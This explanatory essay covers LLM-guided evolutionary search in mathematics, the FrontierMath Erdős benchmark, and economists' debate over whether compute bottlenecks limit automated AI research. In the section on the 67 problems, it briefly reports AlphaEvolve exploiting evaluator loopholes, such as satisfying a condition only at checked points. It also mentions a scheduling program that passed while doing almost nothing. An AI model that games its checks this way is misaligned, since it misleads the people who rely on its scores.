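*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compared an expensive language model with one that cost about a fifteenth as much per input token and a thirtieth as much per output token. On a fairly simple problem about the overlap of a function with itself, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but still cost much less overall, and it could beat the published record for a few dollars.

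On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. So running more trials made up for a weaker model on the first problem, but apparently not on the harder one. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheap ones, perhaps because the weaker models' odd suggestions added variety.

Runs with 20 parallel threads beat the record much sooner than runs with two. However, they used more model calls in total, as the theory of blind search predicts.

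### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

Georgiev and Gómez-Serrano, with coauthors including the mathematician Terence Tao, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, some solved and some open. It found the best known answer to most of them and improved on several, but on others it did worse than mathematicians' published results. Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average.

The choice of evaluator made a large difference. In one problem, the goal was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. Counting the pairs that touch would give no credit for two cylinders that nearly touch, so the team scored the distances between them instead, and the search became faster and more successful. The search for the string of 100 bits had the same advantage when the evaluator returned the number of correct bits. AlphaEvolve also exploited loopholes in evaluators. For example, when an evaluator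 checked a condition only at selected points, a program could break the condition between them.

Hints from people also helped. One experiment searched for small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a finite grid that satisfy a condition about lines. On a grid of *q* × *q* points, AlphaEvolve at first found only sets that left out about *q* log *q* points. The researchers then told it that sets leaving out about *q*^1.5 points were possible, without explaining how to build them. It immediately found sets that left out a number proportional to *q*^1.5, and eventually matched the known result. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve produced a complicated construction that the team simplified by hand into a better one.

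AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that it is good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had taken the time to try, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that they worked for many months to discover the hidden constraints and rewards that would guide the system to valid solutions. Setting up one problem may take only a few hours once somebody has learned how, but the learning is also cognitive labour.

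### Fewer trials

The next systems were designed to use fewer proposals. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing after 150 proposals, where earlier systems had typically needed thousands. It rejects programs that are nearly identical to earlier ones, learns during the run which language models give the best suggestions, and favours editing programs that score well but have few offspring. In ablations on circle packing, progress was slowest when the system always edited the original program, while always editing the best program worked well at first but soon stalled.

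The prompt was part of the reason ShinkaEvolve needed only 150 proposals. Its standard prompt for circle packing suggested putting circles at the corners and edges and named a suitable software package. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, ran the system three times with this prompt, and it reached the published result every time. With a prompt that contained very little expert knowledge, it reached that result in one of three runs. Three runs per prompt is a small sample, but counting only the proposals leaves out the thinking that went into the prompt.

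*TurboEvolve* (2026) describes a system that has the language model write several different programs in each call, so that one bad suggestion doesn't waste the whole prompt. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source system beat ShinkaEvolve and another open system, OpenEvolve, on six of nine problems with matched budgets.

Search guided by language models is still wasteful. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) found that about 30% of the lines that models added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier. This share grew during 118 of 121 runs. Most of the budget went to branches that contributed nothing to the final program. On mathematical problems, ordinary automated tuning of the numbers in an intermediate program often did as well as the rest of the evolutionary run.

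### Evolution against plain sampling

If a language model is good enough, the evolutionary loop might be unnecessary. The simplest alternative is to ask the model for many programs independently and keep the best.

Gideoni and colleagues compared independent sampling with ShinkaEvolve on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, spending $20 per method on each problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. They also tested a slightly more elaborate method that showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. Neither method deliberately favoured programs with high scores. The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so the exact counts could easily change. AlphaEvolve, with an unknown and probably larger budget, did far better than all three on the kissing problem in 11 dimensions, fitting 593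 spheres while the others fitted at most 438.

On one problem, where lower is better, reformulating the problem helped more than changing the search method. AlphaEvolve and all three cheaper methods improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem themselves to allow a larger class of functions and make it easier to optimise. With the same $20, all three of their methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large.

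Oved and colleagues made the comparison on a larger scale. They point out that studies usually give both methods the same number of proposals, which is unfair to sampling because evolutionary prompts have to include earlier programs. On average, an evolutionary proposal used almost six times as many tokens as an independent sample. They therefore used records of 600 runs to compare three evolutionary systems with sampling at equal numbers of tokens.

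| Task | Tokens per proposal, relative to one sample | Best evolved score divided by best sampled score |
|---|---|---|
| Placing points to avoid small triangles (Heilbronn) | 6.0 | 1.23 to 1.28 |
| Planning data transfers | 5.8 | 0.99 to 1.05 |
| Circle packing | 4.6 | 1.01 to 1.04 |
| Scheduling transactions | 7.2 | 1.02 to 1.04 |
| Scheduling language models on servers | 4.8 | 1.00 |

One evolutionary system beat sampling by 2% at scheduling transactions, once the researchers excluded programs that left transactions unscheduled. Its advantage had first appeared to be a factor of five because the evaluator accepted a winning program that scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions.

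A 4% better score can be significant, given that AlphaEvolve's circle-packing record was an improvement of only 0.07%. The ratio doesn't show how many more samples would be needed to match evolution. When the number of samples last doubled, sampling gained nothing on circle packing and less than 4% on any task. The evolved scores were still rising, so a larger budget would probably favour evolution.

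*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) gives an example of this with programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity. Each method had 64 proposals per run. Evolution kept finding better programs, but prompting alone gained little after its first few attempts. Giving each method the same number of proposals again favours evolution, but because prompting alone had already stalled, a few hundred more samples might not have closed the gap.

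In an earlier paper, *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), Oved's group found that the best balance between starting more evolutionary runs and continuing each one for longer depended on the task, the system and the total budget. On one task, the system that looked worst with a single run was the best with forty.

Cumulative selection reduced the number of trials a blind search needed from 10^30 to about a thousand. When a language model proposes whole programs, cumulative selection usually adds a few percent to the score. The model's first attempts already contain much of what a blind search would have had to accumulate, except on tasks like Heilbronn, where editing a good program keeps improving the score.

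### Automated researchers

Some systems now do more of a researcher's job. Over many hours, they read, plan, run experiments and choose what to try next.

Lange and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve on a small problem in AI research. Many large language models contain groups of sub-networks called experts, only a few of which process each token. During training, an extra term in the score keeps the model from overusing some experts and neglecting others. ShinkaEvolve searched for a better term, testing each of 30 versions by training a small model on two billion tokens. The best version added a push towards neglected experts. It consistently did better than a widely used version when the team trained a model with about five times as many parameters.

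Each of those 30 trials took about 10^18 FLOP, by the usual rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token. That is about 200 times the earlier estimate for one language-model proposal. When each trial takes this much compute, spending more compute on a better proposal is worthwhile if it saves even one trial.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents the broader task of inventing training methods and choosing data to make a language model less prone to a known kind of bad behaviour, such as deceiving or flattering users, without making it much less capable. The scores came from public benchmarks. The best methods significantly reduced all ten kinds of failure the team tried. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in longer test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

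Giving the agents initial ideas from experienced human researchers did not improve the results. This is evidence that AI systems can supply some of the cognitive labour in such work, but it doesn't show that computation can do without that labour. People had also identified the ten failures and built tests for them beforehand.

### A fixed budget for open problems

Mathematics offers a cleaner way to compare the effect of a better proposer with that of more spending. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. An AI system must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Each model gets one attempt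 per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, solved two of the 68. Four other models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none. Epoch also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five.

| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
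|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Two solutions against none would be weak evidence of a better model by itself. If all five models were equally good, two random solutions would both come from the same model about one time in five. The repeat attempts are more convincing because Astra solved problems 74 and 126 again in all eight, always for less than $300, while the other four models failed in all eight of theirs. On those two problems, a better proposer succeeded where the others failed with the same budget. Epoch didn't report larger budgets for the other models, so we can't tell from this test whether more spending would have let them catch up.

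More spending did help Astra. All the successes on the other three problems cost more than $300, so the benchmark's limit would have ruled them out. But the returns were poor. The benchmark run solved two problems for about $20,000, while all the attempts together solved five for over $220,000. Successful attempts accounted for less than 3% of the total spending, and nearly all the rest went to problems that Astra never solved. Epoch changed the budgets, the number of attempts and the agent set-up together, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from money and how much from a better set-up.

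A model may also find a proof and fail to write it in Lean. Epoch's example is an earlier OpenAI result on another Erdős problem. The written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked.

In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, which settled many of the remaining problems at once. By 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Progress was much faster than Epoch's own attempts would have suggested, but the results aren't comparable because these people and systems weren't working under a fixed budget.

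Announcements of this kind are hard to use as evidence about compute. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), the paper behind the benchmark, calls announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator" because companies seldom disclose how many problems they tried, what the attempts cost or how much mathematicians helped. When OpenAI announced ten results from Astra in August, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged failures on other major problems, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* noted that the company had not said how many.

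Choosing the right problem may also take much of the research effort. Ryan Fedasiuk, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, pointed out that Sol and Fable had since proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces. By then, their users knew the problem could be solved.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier search in which a proof-finding agent tried all 353 statements about Erdős problems that volunteers had written in Lean at the time, and resolved nine. Those nine belonged to seven problems, only four of which were clearly settled. The agent's success rate of about 2.5% isn't comparable to Astra's 3% in the benchmark run, because nobody had selected the 353 statements for difficulty or interest.

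### Which research has an automatic evaluator?

Every success in this section depended on automatic scoring that was reliable and used little enough computation to be repeated many times. Lean is about as reliable as an evaluator can be. It also extends automatic checking to general theorems, which matters because most open problems in mathematics require a proof rather than an object that can be measured, such as a circle packing. But Lean gives no score for a nearly correct proof, so the proposer has to reach a complete proof without partial scores to guide it.

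Some AI research meets the condition well. Researchers can check whether a program that multiplies matrices on a chip gives the right answer, and measure how fast it runs. AlphaEvolve improved such programs at Google and sped up the training of the language models it runs on. Changes to an optimiser or to the balance between experts also have a clear score, but each test requires training a model, and a gain on a small model may disappear on a large one.

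Other evaluators take little compute but give noisy scores. Lange and colleagues also evolved ways of combining several calls to a language model to answer competition mathematics questions. They scored each candidate on 30 questions, asking each question three times. If every answer were as uncertain as a coin toss, the random error in a score would be about 5 percentage points, and the luckiest of 75 equally good candidates would look about 12 points better than it was. Gideoni and colleagues found that such luck does mislead searches. The methods that automated searches selected did worse on new questions than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer.

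Much AI research has no automatic evaluator. Chen and colleagues needed failures that people already knew how to measure, and a benchmark can't detect a kind of failure that its designers never thought of. Choosing which question to study, or rewriting it as Gideoni and colleagues did, can't be scored until much later. The share of research without an evaluator is hard to estimate, but it includes some of the most important decisions. Whether a new training method works at full size can be scored, but the test can be one of the most expensive experiments a company runs.

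## How compute and research labour trade off in AI laboratories

Much of the dispute over compute bottlenecks has been about one number in economists' standard formula for how well one input can make up for a shortage of another.

### The formula and its ceiling

Call research compute *K*, cognitive labour *L* and the pace of progress in AI software *Y*. The formula, known as the constant-elasticity-of-substitution or CES production function, is

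Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

We can measure K, L and Y relative to today, so that each equals 1 at present. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The number ρ (rho) sets how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is 1, the inputs add up, and a company can swap one for the other at a fixed rate. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), which economists call Cobb–Douglas. If ρ is far below 0, the scarcer input alone limits Y, just as the number of left shoes limits the number of pairs. Economists often report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

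A negative ρ puts a ceiling on the speed of progress. If compute stays at 1 and labour grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and Y approaches α^(1/ρ). With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 2^5, or 32, so even an unlimited supply of researchers would make progress at most 32 times as fast as it is today. At ρ = −0.4 the ceiling is a little under 6. If ρ is zero or positive, there is no ceiling.

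The table gives the pace of progress with today's compute and α = 0.5.

| Cognitive labour, relative to today | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 18 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 times | 316 | 66 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 1,024 | 32 | 5.7 |

The choice of ρ hardly matters with ten times as much labour, but with 100,000 times as much, progress is either about 5 times or 300 times as fast, depending on the ρ chosen.

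### Epoch AI's objection and Davidson's reply

Researchers at Epoch AI argued that if compute and labour are complements, any acceleration driven by software will last only until compute runs short. They knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so they looked at other parts of the economy. In 2014, Oberfield and Raval estimated that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing was 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI thought this was low enough to end a software intelligence explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

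Davidson quotes this argument in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* and says he isn't sure how Epoch AI arrived at "less than an order of magnitude". He reconstructs the figure as the ceiling of about 6. He had heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100.

He gives several reasons to expect a higher ρ in AI research. The economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas a software intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast AI progress, asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one rather than its median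 one. The median guess was six times as fast. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are roughly right, better researchers alone would give a company the maximum speed-up that ρ = −0.4 allows.

Estimates over longer periods also tend to give values of ρ closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because firms need time to reorganise. If a factory suddenly doubles its workforce, the new workers get in the way until somebody finds a better use for them. Davidson thinks that fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks, although they may need experiments to test whether the new arrangement is better.

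He also argues that the compute available for experiments isn't really fixed. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The formula also treats research as limited by its weakest link, but a developer might need only one route that works. Possible routes include careful experiment design, extrapolation from small models, better ways of using existing models, and data that AI systems generate for themselves. These may need different amounts of compute.

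Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible in themselves, because abundant researchers could stop unpromising experiments early, optimise every piece of software and come up with much better ideas. After talking to AI researchers about such possibilities, he considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 fairly implausible, so he concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. But he picks ρ to match his judgement about how fast progress could go, so someone with a different judgement has no reason to accept the result. Davidson himself notes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

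He argues that the exact value of ρ within his range makes little difference until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. This somewhat understates the difference, because with 1,000 times as much labour, progress is already three times as fast at ρ = 0 as at ρ = −0.2. He estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

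### Evolution in the same formula

Davidson's remark that evolution got results with minimal cognitive labour is hard to reconcile with any version of this formula in which ρ is zero or negative. If ρ is negative, L^ρ becomes infinitely large as L falls to zero, and the formula gives Y = 0. Cobb–Douglas, the case where ρ is zero, also gives Y = 0 because it multiplies by L. In both cases, no amount of compute would produce progress without cognitive labour. Evolution did produce brains, so a literal reading implies either that ρ is positive or that research follows some other formula.

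Davidson didn't put a number on this, so this calculation is our own illustration. If ρ is positive and L is zero, Y equals α^(1/ρ) × K. With α = 0.5, a laboratory without researchers needs 2^(1/ρ) times as much compute to match the pace of one that has them. Suppose a laboratory with researchers could reach human-level AI with 10^28 FLOP of research compute, which is a pure guess, and evolution needed Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP. Removing the labour would then multiply the compute needed by 10^13. Setting 2^(1/ρ) equal to 10^13 gives a ρ of about 0.02, just above the top of Davidson's range.

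This figure is much too fragile to settle anything. Almost any enormous ratio gives a small positive ρ. A factor of 10^5 would give 0.06, and 10^25 would give 0.01. The answer also changes with α and with the laboratory we choose as the baseline. Its sign depends on the assumption that evolution used exactly zero labour. If selection had supplied one ten-billionth as much guidance as a laboratory's researchers do, the same factor of 10^13 would fit a ρ of −0.01. That value implies a ceiling on how much labour can speed up research, but the ceiling is about 10^30 times today's pace, which is too high ever to reach.

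Evolution's output was also much lower, because Y is a speed and evolution was extremely slow. If AI research takes a century in total and evolution took a billion years, evolution ran at a ten-millionth of the laboratories' pace. With enough compute, even a ρ of −0.2 allows that pace with a few billionths of the laboratories' labour. So evolution rules out negative values of ρ only if we assume that it involved no guidance at all.

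The kind of model mentioned earlier, which caps the benefit of extra labour, can also fit the evolutionary case. Suppose Y is the square root of K multiplied by a factor *m* for the quality of the thinking. Let *m* be 1 today, three ten-millionths with no thinking, and at most 10 however many brilliant researchers there are. Then 10^13 times as much compute makes up for having no researchers, just as it did at ρ = 0.02. But with today's compute, progress can never be more than ten times as fast as it is now. The two formulas therefore have opposite implications for a software intelligence explosion, even though both fit the evolutionary case.

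The commenter who proposed a model of this type thought it had an awkward consequence, which was that extra labour would eventually become worthless if a company increased its compute and labour together. Davidson replied that he found this less strange, because very small experiments may stop being informative about training runs as those runs grow, and there may be a limit to how well anyone can design an experiment.

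### Slow aliens and three companies

The same commenter gave numbers for the case of the slow researchers, who are aliens that think ten times more slowly than people. The best of them is about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee, and the commenter guessed that their company might progress a tenth as fast as OpenAI. By symmetry, a company whose staff all think ten times faster than people, and are all as good as the best researchers, should progress perhaps ten times as fast as OpenAI or more, since it would be a remarkable coincidence if the benefits of better thinking stopped exactly at the level of OpenAI's current staff.

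The CES formula doesn't have this symmetry when ρ is negative. At ρ = −0.4, a company with a hundredth of today's labour progresses about 26 times more slowly, but one with a hundred times today's labour progresses only about four times faster. Someone who accepts the formula can therefore agree that the aliens would do terribly and still deny that superhuman researchers would speed up progress enormously. But they have to explain why human researchers happen to be near the bend in the curve.

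*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) develops the idea with three imaginary companies that have the same total compute, measured in years of use of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median of today's leading AI companies | Typical mixture after rapid hiring | Level of the world's best 100 |
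| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after it has automated its research with AI systems that think 50 times faster than people. SlowCorp is NormalCorp with the opposite change.

The post's author guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. The author's best guess is about twenty times. Anyone who expects automation to help much less than that has to either explain why the two steps differ or accept that SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp.

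SlowCorp has a fifth of NormalCorp's staff, while AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's staff. Because large teams are hard to coordinate, the author assumes that effective labour grows with headcount to the power 0.7 between SlowCorp and NormalCorp, and to the power 0.3 between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp. Each increase in staff therefore multiplies effective labour by roughly three.

One commenter objected that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher and no methods suited to that ratio. An ordinary large training run takes longer than the week SlowCorp has, so it couldn't complete one. If AI research had always had so many chips and so little labour, people would have automated the tuning of models much earlier and found ways to finish training in a day. SlowCorp would still be slower than NormalCorp, but by a smaller and unknown margin. Part of its handicap comes from using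 methods developed for a different ratio of chips to researchers, and removing that part gives AutomatedCorp no corresponding advantage.

The post itself raises a related objection with a farming example. A farm with a sensible balance of land and water loses most of its wheat if it loses 99% of its water, but gains little from a hundred times as much water. NormalCorp may be balanced in the same way. The author doubts this because the compute used in AI research had grown by over seven orders of magnitude since AlexNet in 2012, and neither compute nor labour had become useless over that period.

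### Near-frontier experiments

That last point fails if total compute is the wrong thing to count. Perhaps progress depends on near-frontier experiments, those that use a fixed share, such as 1%, of the compute of the largest training run. The number that a company can afford is then

100 × (total research compute) / (compute of the largest training run)

Over the past decade both quantities in the fraction have grown enormously, so the number of such experiments may barely have changed. Davidson guesses that it has fallen slightly within companies. He estimates that cognitive labour has grown about a hundredfold, but thinks that duplicated effort and less able recruits reduce the effective increase to about tenfold. With ρ = −0.4, a tenfold increase in labour makes experiments relatively scarcer, but additional labour is still worth having, which is roughly what AI companies report. Better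 algorithms don't help here as they did with total compute, because developers use them to train more capable models instead of smaller ones.

In the original post, Davidson had dismissed this view. He wrote that the number of near-frontier experiments the whole world could run had fallen sharply in ten years, yet algorithmic progress hadn't slowed. A commenter answered that the number per company could have stayed the same. A company that raises its spending on each model from $1 million to $100 million can still use half of its training compute for 500 experiments of 0.1% each.

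The argument depends on whether anyone needs experiments of that size. In the discussion of the three companies in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a commenter, evidently Davidson because he calls the bottleneck post his own, asked whether any number of experiments on models as small as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, could have led people to develop reasoning models. He suspected that such models are too weak for the method to show any benefit. The post's author replied that AutomatedCorp could develop methods for training runs of 10^25 FLOP, where it has enough compute for many experiments, and give up about three orders of magnitude of training compute. The author equated that loss with a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which researchers working many times faster might soon recover. Davidson thought this strategy was plausible.

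The author also guessed that improvements to the brains of rats had generalised fairly well to humans. This fits the history of life in one respect, because human brains use kinds of cell that first evolved in very small animals. But every ancestor with a slightly larger brain was itself a full-size trial, so natural selection could later remove a change that worked only in small brains, without any prediction of how it would work in larger ones.

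The same exchange gives a reason why compute and research labour might not be interchangeable. Surplus chips can run automated searches over designs, but Davidson couldn't think of an equivalent use for surplus research labour when chips are scarce.

Few studies have measured how far small experiments can be trusted. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that algorithms for the initial training of language models had improved by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for the largest. Over five years, that compounds to a factor of about 8 for small models and nearly 100 for large ones. If so, somebody who trained only small models would have missed most of the benefit of recent algorithms. This agrees with the XLab team's finding that researchers had needed large amounts of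 compute to develop the biggest improvements.

The results of the automated research systems described earlier carried over to bigger models, but only to models about five times larger than those used in the search. Going from a near-frontier experiment at 1% of full size to the full run is a hundredfold increase in compute. One commenter guessed that leading companies test new training methods with at least about a hundredth of the final run's compute before relying on them, but admitted having no inside knowledge.

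### Evidence from company data

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their method relies on prices. If compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, and compute is a good replacement for researchers, companies should buy a lot more compute per employee. If they need the two in fixed proportions, the ratio should hardly move. For companies that minimise their costs, the CES formula implies

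ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

where H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The slope of the line is the elasticity of substitution.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes the two strong substitutes. At that value, when compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages, companies use about six times as much of it per employee.

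When they replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, the estimated elasticity of substitution fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make researchers and near-frontier experiments perfect complements, so adding researchers would achieve nothing without more of these experiments.

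The results conflict because compute became cheaper per FLOP but more expensive per near-frontier experiment. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute throughout the period. Since the price of a FLOP fell sharply, that growing share implies that they were substituting compute for labour. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, companies spent a larger share on compute even as it became more expensive, so they apparently couldn't replace it with labour.

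Which version is right matters a great deal in Whitfill and Wu's model. If σ is below 1, a software intelligence explosion can happen only if each improvement to algorithms makes the next so much easier that a fixed human workforce could set off the explosion by itself, which they consider implausible. They point out that if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed drastically. This is evidence against the first version, but it doesn't show that the second is correct.

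The data are too weak to support a firm conclusion either way. The headcounts include all employees, not only researchers. For research compute, Whitfill and Wu had one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. Under this assumption the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, yet the second version estimates how companies adjust that number in response to price. The figures for training compute also appear on both sides of the second version's equation. Its estimate of σ therefore depends on little more than changes in headcount.

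A wrong ratio would not distort the estimates if it were equally wrong every year, but nobody knows whether it was. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Even allowing for different definitions, that ratio of nine to one is far from the one to three used in the estimates.

Whitfill and Wu tried several variations and describe the results as qualitatively similar. The first version gives an elasticity of 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and 2.30 with DeepMind alone. But when they calculated the price of compute differently, it gave 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. This is below the dividing line of 1, but close enough that the true value could be on either side. An elasticity of exactly 0.89 would put the ceiling at roughly 270 times today's pace, whereas 2.58 implies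 no ceiling.

### Experiments on the research process

Whitfill and Wu hoped to follow their study with randomised trials. They also co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which calls the earlier findings inconclusive and suggests that laboratories give different research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. This would be expensive, so the paper also proposes using AI labour instead of people. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both.

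Such a survey would be useful for planning but of little use for estimating the ceiling. With α = 0.5, doubling the labour speeds up progress by 41% if ρ is 0 and by 38% if ρ is −0.4. No manager could detect that difference, yet a ρ of 0 implies no ceiling and a ρ of −0.4 implies a 6-fold ceiling. With ten times the labour, the speed-ups are 3.2-fold and 2.4-fold, and with a hundred times they are 10-fold and 4-fold. A trial would therefore need some teams to have about ten to a hundred times as much labour as others. Laboratories couldn't arrange that with human researchers, but they might with AI systems.

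Cunningham and colleagues think that, for the near future, it is enough to know how much a small improvement in current AI systems speeds up the research that produces the next improvement, without knowing the whole formula. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On their assumptions, AI progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by more than 15%.

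They compare this with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, the company's AI model. Anthropic's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to nothing. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. The authors think the engineers probably overestimated, but they also expect the figure to rise as models improve. The threshold rests on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency and total research effort both tripled each year. If effort is now growing faster than that without a matching increase in algorithmic progress, the true threshold is higher.

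In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the authors call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They don't consider the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### When labour also runs on chips

When people did all the thinking, labour and compute were separate things to buy. An automated researcher runs on chips that could otherwise run experiments, so a company that uses one has to divide its compute between thinking and experiments.

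In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) treats research as a collection of tasks, some of which machines can do. He shows that making machines 1% better at their tasks speeds up progress by 1% multiplied by their share of research spending. If AI systems account for a tenth of the budget, the gain is 0.1%. The tasks that machines can't do limit the gains from larger improvements. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and machines that used to match people on cost become infinitely productive at their tasks. By Jones's formula, progress becomes four times as fast if machines can do half of the tasks and a hundred times as fast if they can do 90%.

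In his model a laboratory can move money from the tasks that have become cheap to those that haven't. In a software intelligence explosion the number of chips is fixed, so the company can only move chips. The CES formula implies a simple rule for doing this. If *s* is the share of chips that does the thinking, people contribute a negligible amount, and α is 0.5, the best division satisfies

s / (1 − s) = q^(σ − 1)

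where *q* is the amount of thinking that a chip provides, relative to the level at which an even split is best.

If thinking came to need a thousandth as much compute, the best way for a company to divide its chips between thinking and experiments would depend on σ. If σ is 1, it should go on dividing them equally. If σ is about 0.7, as in manufacturing, it should use only 12% of them for thinking, because it would have plenty of ideas and too few experiments. If σ is 2.58, as Whitfill and Wu estimate, it should use nearly all of them for thinking. Once AI systems do most of the research, how a company divides its chips will therefore show whether σ is above or below 1.

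The choices visible so far come from an earlier stage. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months, but they found no figures for the size of that share at any company. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August, which would be about $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. Most of the increase came after late July, and Willison's best guess is that staff had just gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

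This growth suggests that companies buy much more machine thinking when its quality improves. It doesn't show that thinking can replace experiments, because coding agents have taken over work that people used to do, and spending on them would have risen from almost nothing whatever the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments.

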